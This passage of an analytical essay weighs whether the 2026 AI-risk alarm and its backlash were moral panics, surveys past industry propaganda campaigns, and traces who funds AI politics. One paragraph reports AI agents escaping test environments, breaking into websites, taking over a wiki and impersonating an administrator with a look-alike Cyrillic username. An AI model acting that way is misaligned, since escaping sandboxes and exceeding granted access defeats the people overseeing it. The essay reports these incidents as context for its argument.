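The analysis is good evidence that people with a stake in light regulation joined the backlash loudly. Anyone can look up the posts, so The Midas Project's own interests matter little on that point. They matter more for the choice of accounts, because Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative. Suppose 1,000 accounts attacked AI safety that month and 30 had industry ties. A search for the most persistent critics might return 40 accounts, 25 with ties. The backlash would then seem to come mostly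 from the industry, although 97% of the critics had no connection to it. But if the other 970 were mainly repeating those 25, the search would have found the accounts that mattered. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a random sample of all the hostile posts and a record of who made each argument first.

The spike in posts doesn't show coordination either. Independent critics would have posted at the same time, because everyone was discussing Coxon that week. Goertzel's case has a similar weakness, since it also relies on timing and on who knows whom. Several of the accounts Johnston names, such as Andreessen Horowitz's, use their owners' real names, so the owners are open advocates unless they were also secretly paying other people to post.

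### Four criteria, applied to both sides

The alarm easily meets the criterion of concern. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. The 173 million views are weaker evidence, because X counts each time it displays a post, so the views came from fewer than 173 million people, not all of whom were persuaded. The critics were clearly concerned too, about regulation and the safety movement's influence, though Johnston's evidence covers only dozens of accounts.

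Hostility fits the backlash better than it fits the alarm. Coxon accused two companies of recklessness, but Amodei replied that he largely agreed, which folk devils do not normally do. The attacks on safety advocates look much more like Cohen's account. They reduced a varied set of researchers, donors and former employees to one stereotype, the "doomer", and associated it with the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Goertzel does this too, but concedes that blaming the whole movement for Bankman-Fried's crimes would be unfair.

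There was some consensus behind the alarm. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Politicians in Britain called for a treaty or a ban. But the US president was calling the fear a hoax, a major exception to any consensus. The backlash had the support of the White House and much of the technology industry's right wing, but it had less support across party lines than the alarm did, despite Stewartson and a few others.

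Both reactions were sudden, so they meet the first half of the volatility criterion. The second half is harder to judge because a panic may subside quickly and still leave laws behind. The federal AI bills under consideration in December could be left over from a panic or a sensible response to a lasting problem.

The elite theory doesn't explain the start of the alarm well, because the most powerful politician in the country opposed it. A mixture of the grassroots and interest-group theories fits better, since the public was already unhappy with the industry and safety groups had an argument ready when people started to listen. The elite and interest-group theories both partly explain the backlash, given who was posting.

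### Out of proportion to what?

The remaining criterion is disproportion. An alarm is a panic only if it exceeds the danger, so nobody can apply the criterion without some view of how large the danger is. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington raised this problem in 1986, when he objected that scholars who called the British alarm over mugging a panic had no sound way of saying what a proportionate reaction would have been. Hier, another sociologist, reports that some scholars rejected the whole concept because it tends to imply that the public is being irrational.

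Goode defends the concept with the American scare over LSD in the 1960s, which involved stereotyping, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. One claim was that the drug broke users' chromosomes. Scientists could test that, and later studies found little support for it at ordinary doses. Researchers can judge whether a fear is disproportionate when they can measure the harm and compare it with what people feared, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

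Whether the alarm was an overreaction depends heavily on the probability one starts with. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, the expected loss among eight billion people is 800 million deaths, or 80 million a year. That is more people than now die each year from all causes, and it is hard to see how a few weeks of alarming television coverage could be excessive. If Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is still 800,000 deaths a year, more than malaria causes. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 800 deaths a year, and the alarm of September 2026 was far out of proportion to the risk.

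Whether the backlash was proportionate depends largely on the same number. If the danger is negligible, the people spreading fear of it may soon burden a useful technology with needless rules, and anger at them is understandable. If the danger is anywhere near 10%, it was reckless to call the warnings a hoax. Someone who calls either reaction a moral panic has therefore already taken a position on the risk, and the label adds no evidence for it.

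Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested some indirect signs of disproportion, such as invented figures or attention that rises when the danger has not. The second sign seems to be present, because AI did not become 28 times more dangerous between Leike's post and Coxon's, let alone in one week of September. But one would also expect a sudden jump in attention if people had been paying too little before.

The alarm was based on real events. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, lists three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one of them, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. They also impersonated an administrator by copying the username with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Moody nevertheless objects to the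 word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures the practical issues.

People who think the alarm is excessive can accept all of this and still reply that an agent misusing a wiki is a security problem, and that getting from there to everyone's death takes a long chain of further assumptions. The 10% figure isn't based on a measured failure rate, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so agreement among people in the field is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion isn't enough either, because that method would justify alarm about almost anything. Techdirt filed Moody's article under "Pascal's-AI-wager", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Fear can also do harm if it delays medicines or leads to bad laws.

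I find much of this persuasive as a reason to distrust the 10% figure, but it does not show that the true figure is low enough for the alarm to count as a panic.

Thierer's approach has the same problem. Letting people adapt and correcting harms as they appear is sensible when early mistakes are survivable, as they were with radio dramas. Thierer has accepted that precaution can be justified when a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute is over whether it is probable and how soon it could happen.

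## The historical record: campaigns over earlier technologies

Nobody yet knows how dangerous AI will turn out to be, so it is hard to say who is exaggerating. Older technologies are easier to judge because historians know roughly how much harm electric wires, cigarettes and leaded petrol did. In several cases, a court, an investigator or a thief has also made public the private letters of the people who paid for the publicity campaigns.

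### The executioner's current

In the late 1880s two kinds of electric lighting competed in American cities. Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current at about 110 volts. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which a transformer could raise to thousands of volts for transmission and lower again near the customer's house. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much heat in the same wire, so high-voltage lines could use less copper.

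High voltage also killed people. In the spring of 1888 a boy, a clerk and a lineman died in New York after touching wires that carried alternating current. Harold Brown, an engineer who seems to have had no link to Edison at that point, wrote to the *New York Evening Post* on 5 June that companies used the "fatal" current only to save money on copper. Three days later he asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to cap alternating current at 300 volts. The cap would have cost Edison nothing and taken away most of Westinghouse's advantage, making it a very clear case of what economists call raising a rival's costs.

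Edison lent Brown a laboratory and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July, in a lecture room at Columbia College, Brown shocked a caged dog with direct current of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the first shocks had probably weakened the dog, so four days later Brown killed three more with alternating current. In December, at Edison's laboratory, he killed four calves and a lame horse the same way. Brown gave none of these larger animals direct current. The December tests therefore showed that alternating current could kill an animal heavier than a man, but not that direct current was any safer.

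New York had just replaced hanging with electrocution, without specifying the type of current. After the December tests, a society of doctors and lawyers recommended alternating current. Brown exploited the recommendation by sending out a circular with phrases such as "executioner's current" in bold type, according to Hughes (1958) in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*. He also obtained Westinghouse generators for the state's prisons, so that the public would associate a competitor's product with killing murderers.

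Brown always denied working for Edison. On 25 August 1889, the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters from his files. In one, Frank Seymour Hastings, the treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, gave Brown a list of Missouri officials and suggested sending each a pamphlet. In another, Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to show the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, where a local company was about to install alternating current, and Edison signed one. Kennelly suggested an experiment that would help Brown's side at the hearing on the first execution, and Brown replied that he had acted on the suggestion in his testimony.

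The most damaging was Brown's letter to Edison of 27 March 1889. In it, Brown asked for $5,000 to help buy the prison machines and stage a public test that would embarrass Westinghouse, and promised that "it will be done apparently by the T.-H Company". T.-H was Thomson-Houston, another electrical firm, which was discussing a merger with Edison's. Hughes points out that the company made a good cover because the public did not think of it as an enemy of alternating current. It also sold alternating-current equipment.

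Hughes could not find the original of the letter to Edison in Edison's archive. He still thinks the published letters are genuine, because Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever had stolen papers from his desk and noted that the *Sun* had printed some of those papers.

Edison seems to have meant what he said. In a private letter of November 1886, long before Brown appeared, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. The danger was real, though Brown inflated it. He publicly blamed alternating current for thirty deaths, but Westinghouse's agents could confirm only one. In October 1889 Brown sent Edison a count of all deaths from electric lighting: 10 in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He took the increase as proof against alternating current. But electric lighting was spreading fast, and Westinghouse said it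 had taken orders for 48,000 lights in one month of 1888. Deaths could have quadrupled without any lamp becoming more dangerous.

The industry's reassurances were no better. Its trade body, the National Electric Light Association, resolved unanimously that neither current was dangerous. On 11 October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on the wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan, and his body hung there for most of an hour. Reporters who had recently mocked Brown now followed him around the city. By November Brown had told Edison that the Health Department's report recommended a limit of 260 volts. The city instead cut down the overhead lines, which removed much of the hazard without outlawing the technology.

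Westinghouse fought back with similar methods. An expensive lawyer took up the appeal of William Kemmler, the first man sentenced to the electric chair, and everyone involved assumed that Westinghouse was paying. Westinghouse also proposed a safety rule of his own, which would have allowed a current into homes only if it had passed through a transformer. This would have excluded Edison's current, which could not pass through one. Hughes suspects that even the name "direct current" began as propaganda. The usual term was "continuous current", and an advocate of alternating current may have preferred "direct" because it reminded people that Edison's current came straight into the house.

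In February 1890, Edison took part in a Virginia hearing on a bill to restrict alternating current. Opponents told legislators that only two of the state's fourteen towns with electricity used his system, and the bill failed. A similar bill nearly passed in Ohio. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating current, and by 1917 more than 95% of American electricity was alternating current. Brown's campaign had led to the use of Westinghouse's machines for executions, but it hardly slowed their adoption for other purposes.

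### The railroads and the Supreme Court

The railroads were still fighting over truck weight limits twenty years after the 1930s, when Stigler's data were collected. Twenty-four eastern railroads hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to persuade people that heavy trucks ruined roads, broke the law and caused accidents. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals, the truckers alleged that this campaign began in about May 1949. Byoir wrote much of the material, and seemingly independent citizens and civic groups put it out as their own, which publicists called the third-party technique. The governor of Pennsylvania then vetoed the "Fair Truck Bill", which would have allowed heavier loads.

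In 1953, 41 trucking companies and their association sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, and won in the lower courts. The trial judge did not expressly find any particular claim false, but concluded that the railroads would "take a dramatic fragment of truth" and repeat it until it became a falsehood.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Justice Hugo Black's opinion said that the Sherman Act forbids restraints of trade created by private parties, and that when a valid law restrains trade, the restraint is the government's doing. Jointly asking for such a law is therefore quite different from fixing prices. Punishing firms for asking would cut legislators off from the people they represent, and it would raise a constitutional problem because the Bill of Rights protects the right to petition.

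The railroads' wish to destroy their competitors made no difference. Black observed that people who hope to gain from a law probably supply much of the information governments act on, and that silencing them would deprive governments of it.

Black called the deception "reprehensible". But the Sherman Act regulates business, and Congress had always been cautious about regulating politics, so the Court would not apply the Act to political dishonesty. Black also noted that the lower courts had been inconsistent, since the trial judge had excused the truckers for getting people in other industries to write to legislators without mentioning who had asked them to. On the harm to the truckers' reputation, Black thought that almost any publicity campaign for a law will hurt somebody, and that a ban on knowingly causing such harm would outlaw all such campaigns.

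The Court left an exception for a campaign that is a "mere sham", in which the appeal to government is just a cover for a direct attack on a competitor's business. The exception did not apply to the railroads because they really wanted the laws.

*Noerr* held only that antitrust law was the wrong way to police deceptive campaigns for legislation, so Congress can still try other means, such as compulsory disclosure. Under the ruling, though, an AI company that secretly paid civic groups to demand a rule against its rival would have a strong defence to an antitrust suit, as long as it sincerely wanted the rule.

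The railroads' victory in Pennsylvania didn't last either. By the time the Court ruled, the state had passed a new bill raising the weight limits.

### Schoolbooks for the power companies

By the 1920s, the National Electric Light Association was fighting a different threat, public ownership. It represented more than 500 private utilities that produced over 90% of the country's electricity, according to DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023). These companies had left most of the countryside without power. Nearly 70% of farmers in northern Europe had electricity, compared with under 10% in the United States, according to an essay from the RSA, a British learned society. General Electric had written off 1.9 million American farmers as too poor to become customers. Reformers wanted laws under which the government would generate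 and distribute power itself, and the utilities wanted to prevent them.

The historian Naomi Oreskes (2023) describes how the association hired academics to rewrite textbooks and devise courses that favoured private enterprise. In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Oreskes said it also worked through several front organisations and pressed institutions to drop textbooks it disliked. *Education*, a *Time* article from the period, described how such a campaign might work. A company could alter a paragraph here and there, send "inconspicuous checks" to teachers who equated state ownership with Bolshevism, and wait for the children to become taxpayers. *Time* noted that some people would call this pernicious and others informative.

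Oreskes is a critic of free-market advocacy, but a federal investigation also documented the core of the story. In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the power industry. The commission spent the first phase on propaganda in schools, colleges and the press, according to Time's *Utilities*, published when the second phase began. The commission published the evidence in a separate volume, *Public utilities. Utility corporations, report to Senate* (1936). In the best-known remark from the hearings, Merlin Aylesworth, the association's managing director, had told utility men not to worry about the cost because "the public pays the expense". He meant that the companies could recover it through electricity bills, so parents helped pay for the propaganda aimed at their own children.

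It is hard to say how much this achieved. Presidents Coolidge and Hoover both blocked plans for a federal power business at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which suited the industry. But in 1933 Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and in 1935 it passed a law to break up the big utility holding companies. The exposure probably helped, but by then the Depression and the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire had ruined many investors, who might have turned against the industry even if they had never heard about the textbooks.

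### "Loony gas"

In the early 1920s General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey began to sell petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking. They called it "Ethyl", a name that left out the lead. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some of them after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and several cities and states banned leaded petrol.

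The companies argued that the deaths were a factory problem and that leaded petrol posed no danger to drivers. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, disagreed. He expected the exhaust to poison people so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed.

In 1985, the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz found that General Motors had paid for the main reassuring study, by the federal Bureau of Mines. The bureau agreed to write "Ethyl" instead of "lead", and a later contract gave the company the right to approve the text before publication. At a conference called by the Surgeon General in May 1925, Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that giving it up merely out of fear would be a blunder. An expert committee then studied a few hundred drivers and garage workers for about seven months, found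 no good grounds for a ban, and urged the government to keep studying the question as use spread. The government left most of that research to the industry for the next forty years.

Henderson was right. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 the researchers Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person.

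The alarm of 1924 was sudden and hostile, had a lurid nickname, and would have met most of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic. Dismissing it on those grounds would have been badly wrong, because nobody had yet done the long study that could have shown whether the fear was out of proportion. Howard's side had no more evidence about slow poisoning than Henderson's did, but it was already selling its product and profited for as long as the question stayed open.

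### A frank statement

The cigarette companies also wanted time. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, their heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to hire the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954, the companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration", and announced a research committee.

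Tobacco companies openly signed the 1954 "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," which announced a committee to research smoking and health. They concealed what they already knew and the committee's intended purpose, which was to keep the question of harm looking open. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research eleven months earlier and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents like Teague's review. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for decades.

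An open signature therefore gives readers only limited protection. When they see that a company signed a statement, they can discount what it says about its product, but they may not think to discount the scientists it is about to fund.

The statement succeeded on the measure that mattered to the companies, cigarette consumption. Consumption had dipped in 1953 and 1954, but it recovered and kept rising until the early 1960s. The first federal law on cigarette warnings, passed in 1965, required a mild warning on each packet but also protected the industry by preventing states from requiring a stronger one.

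As more places restricted smoking, tobacco companies needed smokers to speak up for them. In 1993 Philip Morris and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance, which recruited members in bars and by post. Like the people named on Build American AI's list, the members were real, and many surely resented smoking bans, but Philip Morris conceived and funded the organisation. A year later the company backed Proposition 188, a California ballot measure that would have replaced strict local rules with a looser statewide one. It did so through a committee called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, which a voter could easily have taken for a health campaign. Health groups told voters who was paying for the measure, and about 70% voted no.

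### Eighteen million fake comments

The internet made it much cheaper to invent supporters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported the findings for the Associated Press:

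| Source of the fake comments | Position on net neutrality | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | Against | More than 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old in California | For | More than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified, many with addresses outside the US | For | More than 1.6 million |

Slightly more of the fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it, but only the opponents are known to have had an industry's money. Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its comments, or a little under 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to internal documents, the purpose was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover".

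The group had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details to sell. These firms copied names they already had and falsely said that those people had agreed to take part. One used details from a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies that wanted the repeal had "direct knowledge of fraud", and so concluded that they had broken no New York law. Those companies paid no penalty, but the Attorney General criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

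They got the repeal in December 2017, but Pai had opposed the rules since 2015 and hardly needed convincing. The fake comments did more damage to the comment process. They outnumbered the other comments by about four to one, and anyone who wanted to ignore the public could now say that the whole file was junk. In 2018 Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates. Of the roughly 800,000 comments left, 99.7% opposed the repeal, though people who write their own letters to a regulator aren't typical voters.

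In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported, from internal emails, that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had hired Targeted Victory to campaign against TikTok. Targeted Victory is a Republican consulting firm whose founder now helps to run Leading the Future. The firm placed opinion articles and letters by real people in regional newspapers about TikTok's danger to children, without mentioning Meta. It also encouraged local reporters to cover harmful TikTok "challenges". One of these, a supposed dare among pupils to slap a teacher, did not exist on TikTok, and the rumour about it had started on Facebook.

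Meta's spokesman defended the work by saying that every platform should face scrutiny in keeping with its growth. Two years later Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mostly out of fear of the Chinese government. Nobody has shown that the letters about schoolchildren affected the vote. Some of the worry about TikTok was reasonable, but parents had no way of knowing that the app's largest competitor was paying to spread it.

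### The crypto voter

The cryptocurrency industry's campaign most resembles today's AI politics, and it was much less secretive. Coinbase, the most popular American cryptocurrency exchange, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto and was one of the largest donors to Fairshake, a super PAC. Both groups wanted light rules for the industry. Transformer reports that the two had no formal connection but often worked in alignment, and that many people credit the strategy to Chris Lehane, who now works for OpenAI.

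Fairshake and its affiliates made crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election. They spent about $40 million of that on defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of the industry. Fairshake named its donors, but its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency, so viewers in Ohio could watch dozens of them without learning what the donors wanted.

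Stand With Crypto mobilised public support for the crypto industry. It gave each candidate a letter grade, organised local chapters whose members wrote to Congress, and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. In Transformer's judgement, few members became effective organisers, and there was never a significant bloc of crypto voters. But journalists who said there was no such bloc had to add that Stand With Crypto's numbers suggested otherwise, and politicians could not easily dismiss the industry's demands without seeming to dismiss their own constituents.

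Congress passed the crypto industry's first major bill, on digital coins tied to the dollar, in July 2025. Fairshake was only partly responsible, because the president had also campaigned in support of crypto. But politicians had seen the super PAC help defeat Brown, so it may not need to spend much to influence them in future races.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes the AI industry's donors as "closely tracking" this model. The centre campaigns for tighter limits on political money and may be inclined to see a pattern, but the overlap is easy to check. Andreessen Horowitz has funded both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and Build American AI's list of advocates looks much like Stand With Crypto's.

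The cryptocurrency campaign's model may not work well for AI. Most voters had no opinion about how to regulate cryptocurrency, so a few thousand organised people could pass for the public. The public already has opinions about AI. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Organisers with a mailing list will find it harder to present their supporters as the public when so many people already object.

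### The campaigns nobody caught

Most of these sponsors made their case through someone the public trusted more, such as an engineer, a civic group, a professor or a worried parent. The frightening claims usually contained some truth. Overhead wires did kill people and heavy trucks do wear out roads, so a legislator who learned who had paid Brown or Byoir would still not have known what to do about either problem. The sponsors' rivals often behaved just as badly.

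Campaigns to delay regulation did better than campaigns to stop a competitor. The lead and tobacco industries gained decades from public uncertainty, while Westinghouse and the truckers got what they wanted within a few years despite the campaigns against them. One possible reason is that a company defending a product already on sale wins whenever legislators don't act, and they usually don't. If so, reassuring the public would work better than frightening it, but a handful of cases is weak evidence for a general rule.

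The record is even thinner because it includes only campaigns that came to light. Somebody robbed Brown's desk, the truckers sued, the Senate ordered an inquiry and an insider passed emails to a newspaper. Suppose companies run 100 hidden campaigns, 80 careful and 20 careless. If investigators catch one in twenty of the careful campaigns and half of the careless ones, they will catch 14, of which 10 are careless. A historian who studied those 14 would wrongly conclude that most hidden campaigns are careless. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, make this point about the fake net neutrality comments, which investigators detected because they were relatively crude. They expect AI to produce fakes that read as if real citizens wrote them.

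The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because a group that says openly who funds it and argues honestly for a rule leaves no scandal to uncover. A list of famous cases therefore makes political persuasion look more crooked than it is. Nobody knows how common hidden campaigns are, but one clue is in a footnote to *Noerr*. The railroads interviewed several public relations firms before they chose Byoir, and every firm's proposal included the third-party technique.

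## Financial filings: who pays for AI politics in the United States

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna Brockman, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, on 12 September 2025. Both gifts are on public record because super PACs must name their donors. Nonprofits have to disclose much less, and AI donors on all sides give to both kinds of group.

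### What the law makes public, and when

A super PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign money. In an election year it files monthly or quarterly, and quarterly filers add a report just before the election and another a month after it. It must report spending for or against a candidate sooner. PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of such spending, gives the deadline as 48 hours for $10,000 or more, and 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the vote.

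Voters can therefore learn quickly that a super PAC is attacking a candidate, but they may have to wait to find out who paid. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) with the FEC on 3 December, covering 15 October to 23 November. The name of anyone who gave in the last 20 days before the election could go undisclosed until a month after it.

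A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can keep its donors' names private and doesn't have to reveal how much it has raised until it files its yearly tax return, as Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains. A group that uses the calendar year must file by the following May and can get an extension to November, so some totals for 2026 may not appear until a year after the election. Payments for federal campaign advertisements and donations to super PACs do appear in FEC records. Each state has its own rules for state elections.

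Tax returns are better at showing where money went than who gave it. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* used them to show that over 75% of spending by American Resolve, a technology nonprofit, in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory, the firm Meta once hired to campaign against TikTok. The returns do not identify who gave American Resolve the $505,000 it received in 2022.

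### Following a dollar

The public can trace money that Greg Brockman gave to the super PAC Leading the Future in September 2025 as far as the group's nonprofit, Build American AI. By the end of that year, according to the news site NOTUS, Leading the Future had passed money to the nonprofit and to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Leading the Future had to report its payment to Build American AI, which also receives money from other people. If the nonprofit then pays for an advertisement about beating China, or pays an influencer, a viewer can trace the funding back to Leading the Future and Brockman, but cannot learn what share of the nonprofit's budget Leading the Future supplied.

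Money also moves the other way, from nonprofits to super PACs. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules, gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Jobs and Democracy complied with the law by naming Public First Action as the donor, but that disclosure doesn't identify who gave Public First Action the money.

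Leading the Future's affiliates have also made it hard to see whom they pay. American Mission has reported paying $17.4 million to a new Delaware company, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has reported paying $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that the two super PACs were hiding the real recipients of over 90% of their spending (Birnbaum, Bloomberg, 2026). Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the FEC has too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

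### The two main networks

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, lists $80.8 million raised by the network and $37.6 million spent across 50 races. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together. These four people supplied about 93% of the money, which is roughly what Olson's theory of small groups would predict. Smaller donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

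Some published totals are larger. By spring the network was announcing more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Koltai (2026), in the Bellingcat investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $125 million. A lower total than either fits the accounts better. Koltai also reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, and it finished the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Together those sums come to a little over $72 million. If the super PAC had received $125 million, it should have had more than $70 million left.

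The larger totals may include promises, or gifts to Build American AI that don't appear in FEC filings. Brockman withdrew a promised second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

Public First is the main rival network and wants stronger AI rules. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs under it: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which supports both. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which can spend it on elections.

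If Public First Action has kept to Anthropic's condition, other donors paid for the campaign advertisements. Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values have taken in about $23 million, mostly from the nonprofit. In the spring, former congressman Brad Carson, one of Public First Action's leaders, said it had more than $50 million in the bank. Anthropic had given $20 million by then and was its only publicly known donor. If Carson was right, at least $30 million came from donors the nonprofit does not have to name.

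The condition may also limit election spending less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the gift for the whole education programme and spend its own $30 million on elections. Election spending triples, even though all the company's money goes to education. No public evidence shows that Public First Action did this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without seeing its budget.

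### The smaller groups

The White House adviser David Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4). Leading the Future had annoyed some of the president's allies by supporting Democrats as well as Republicans, and Transformer reports that they saw the new group as the solution. It has pledged around $100 million, and its donors reportedly include the Winklevoss twins, both cryptocurrency investors (The Next Web, 2026). Pledges by 501(c)(4)s are nearly impossible to check until the groups' tax returns become public.

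Meta puts company money into its own committees, such as the American Technology Excellence Project, and has concentrated on state races. Most of that spending therefore appears in state records, not federal totals.

Curi reports that groups and individual donors on the safety side had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by October. Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million across a super PAC and a nonprofit. Some of the individual donors are AI researchers, including one at OpenAI who gave to the side opposing the one Brockman funds.

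### A company's money and its president's

The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their executives to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. That total includes both corporate money, such as Anthropic's $40 million, which its shareholders paid for, and personal money, such as the Brockmans' $25 million.

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June OpenAI added that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. The newsletter Obsolete, a harsh critic of OpenAI, collects evidence of ties between the company and these groups. According to WIRED, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, "helped set up" Leading the Future, though Lehane says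 he has no part in running it. Brockman told WIRED that his political gifts served OpenAI's mission. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, but OpenAI again denied funding the group.

The FEC filings for the super PACs support OpenAI's denial, because they list the Brockmans and not the company. Build American AI's donor list is private, so Leamer's message is hard to confirm or dismiss. Even if the denial is accurate, it may make little difference in Congress. The policy strategist Dave Kasten wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. A legislator who believes the two want the same things will respond to the super PAC as if OpenAI had funded it.

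### One race in New York

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records published in The Intercept five days before the November election, found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

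Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, which is so Democratic that the primary decides who gets the seat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent far more supporting him, about $13 million based on Sledge's total or about $15 million according to Stan. Three AI-focused groups together spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

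In June Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but the seat went to another supporter of the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supports a moratorium on new data centres.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and another explanation for part of the rise is that Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by well over half.

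### November

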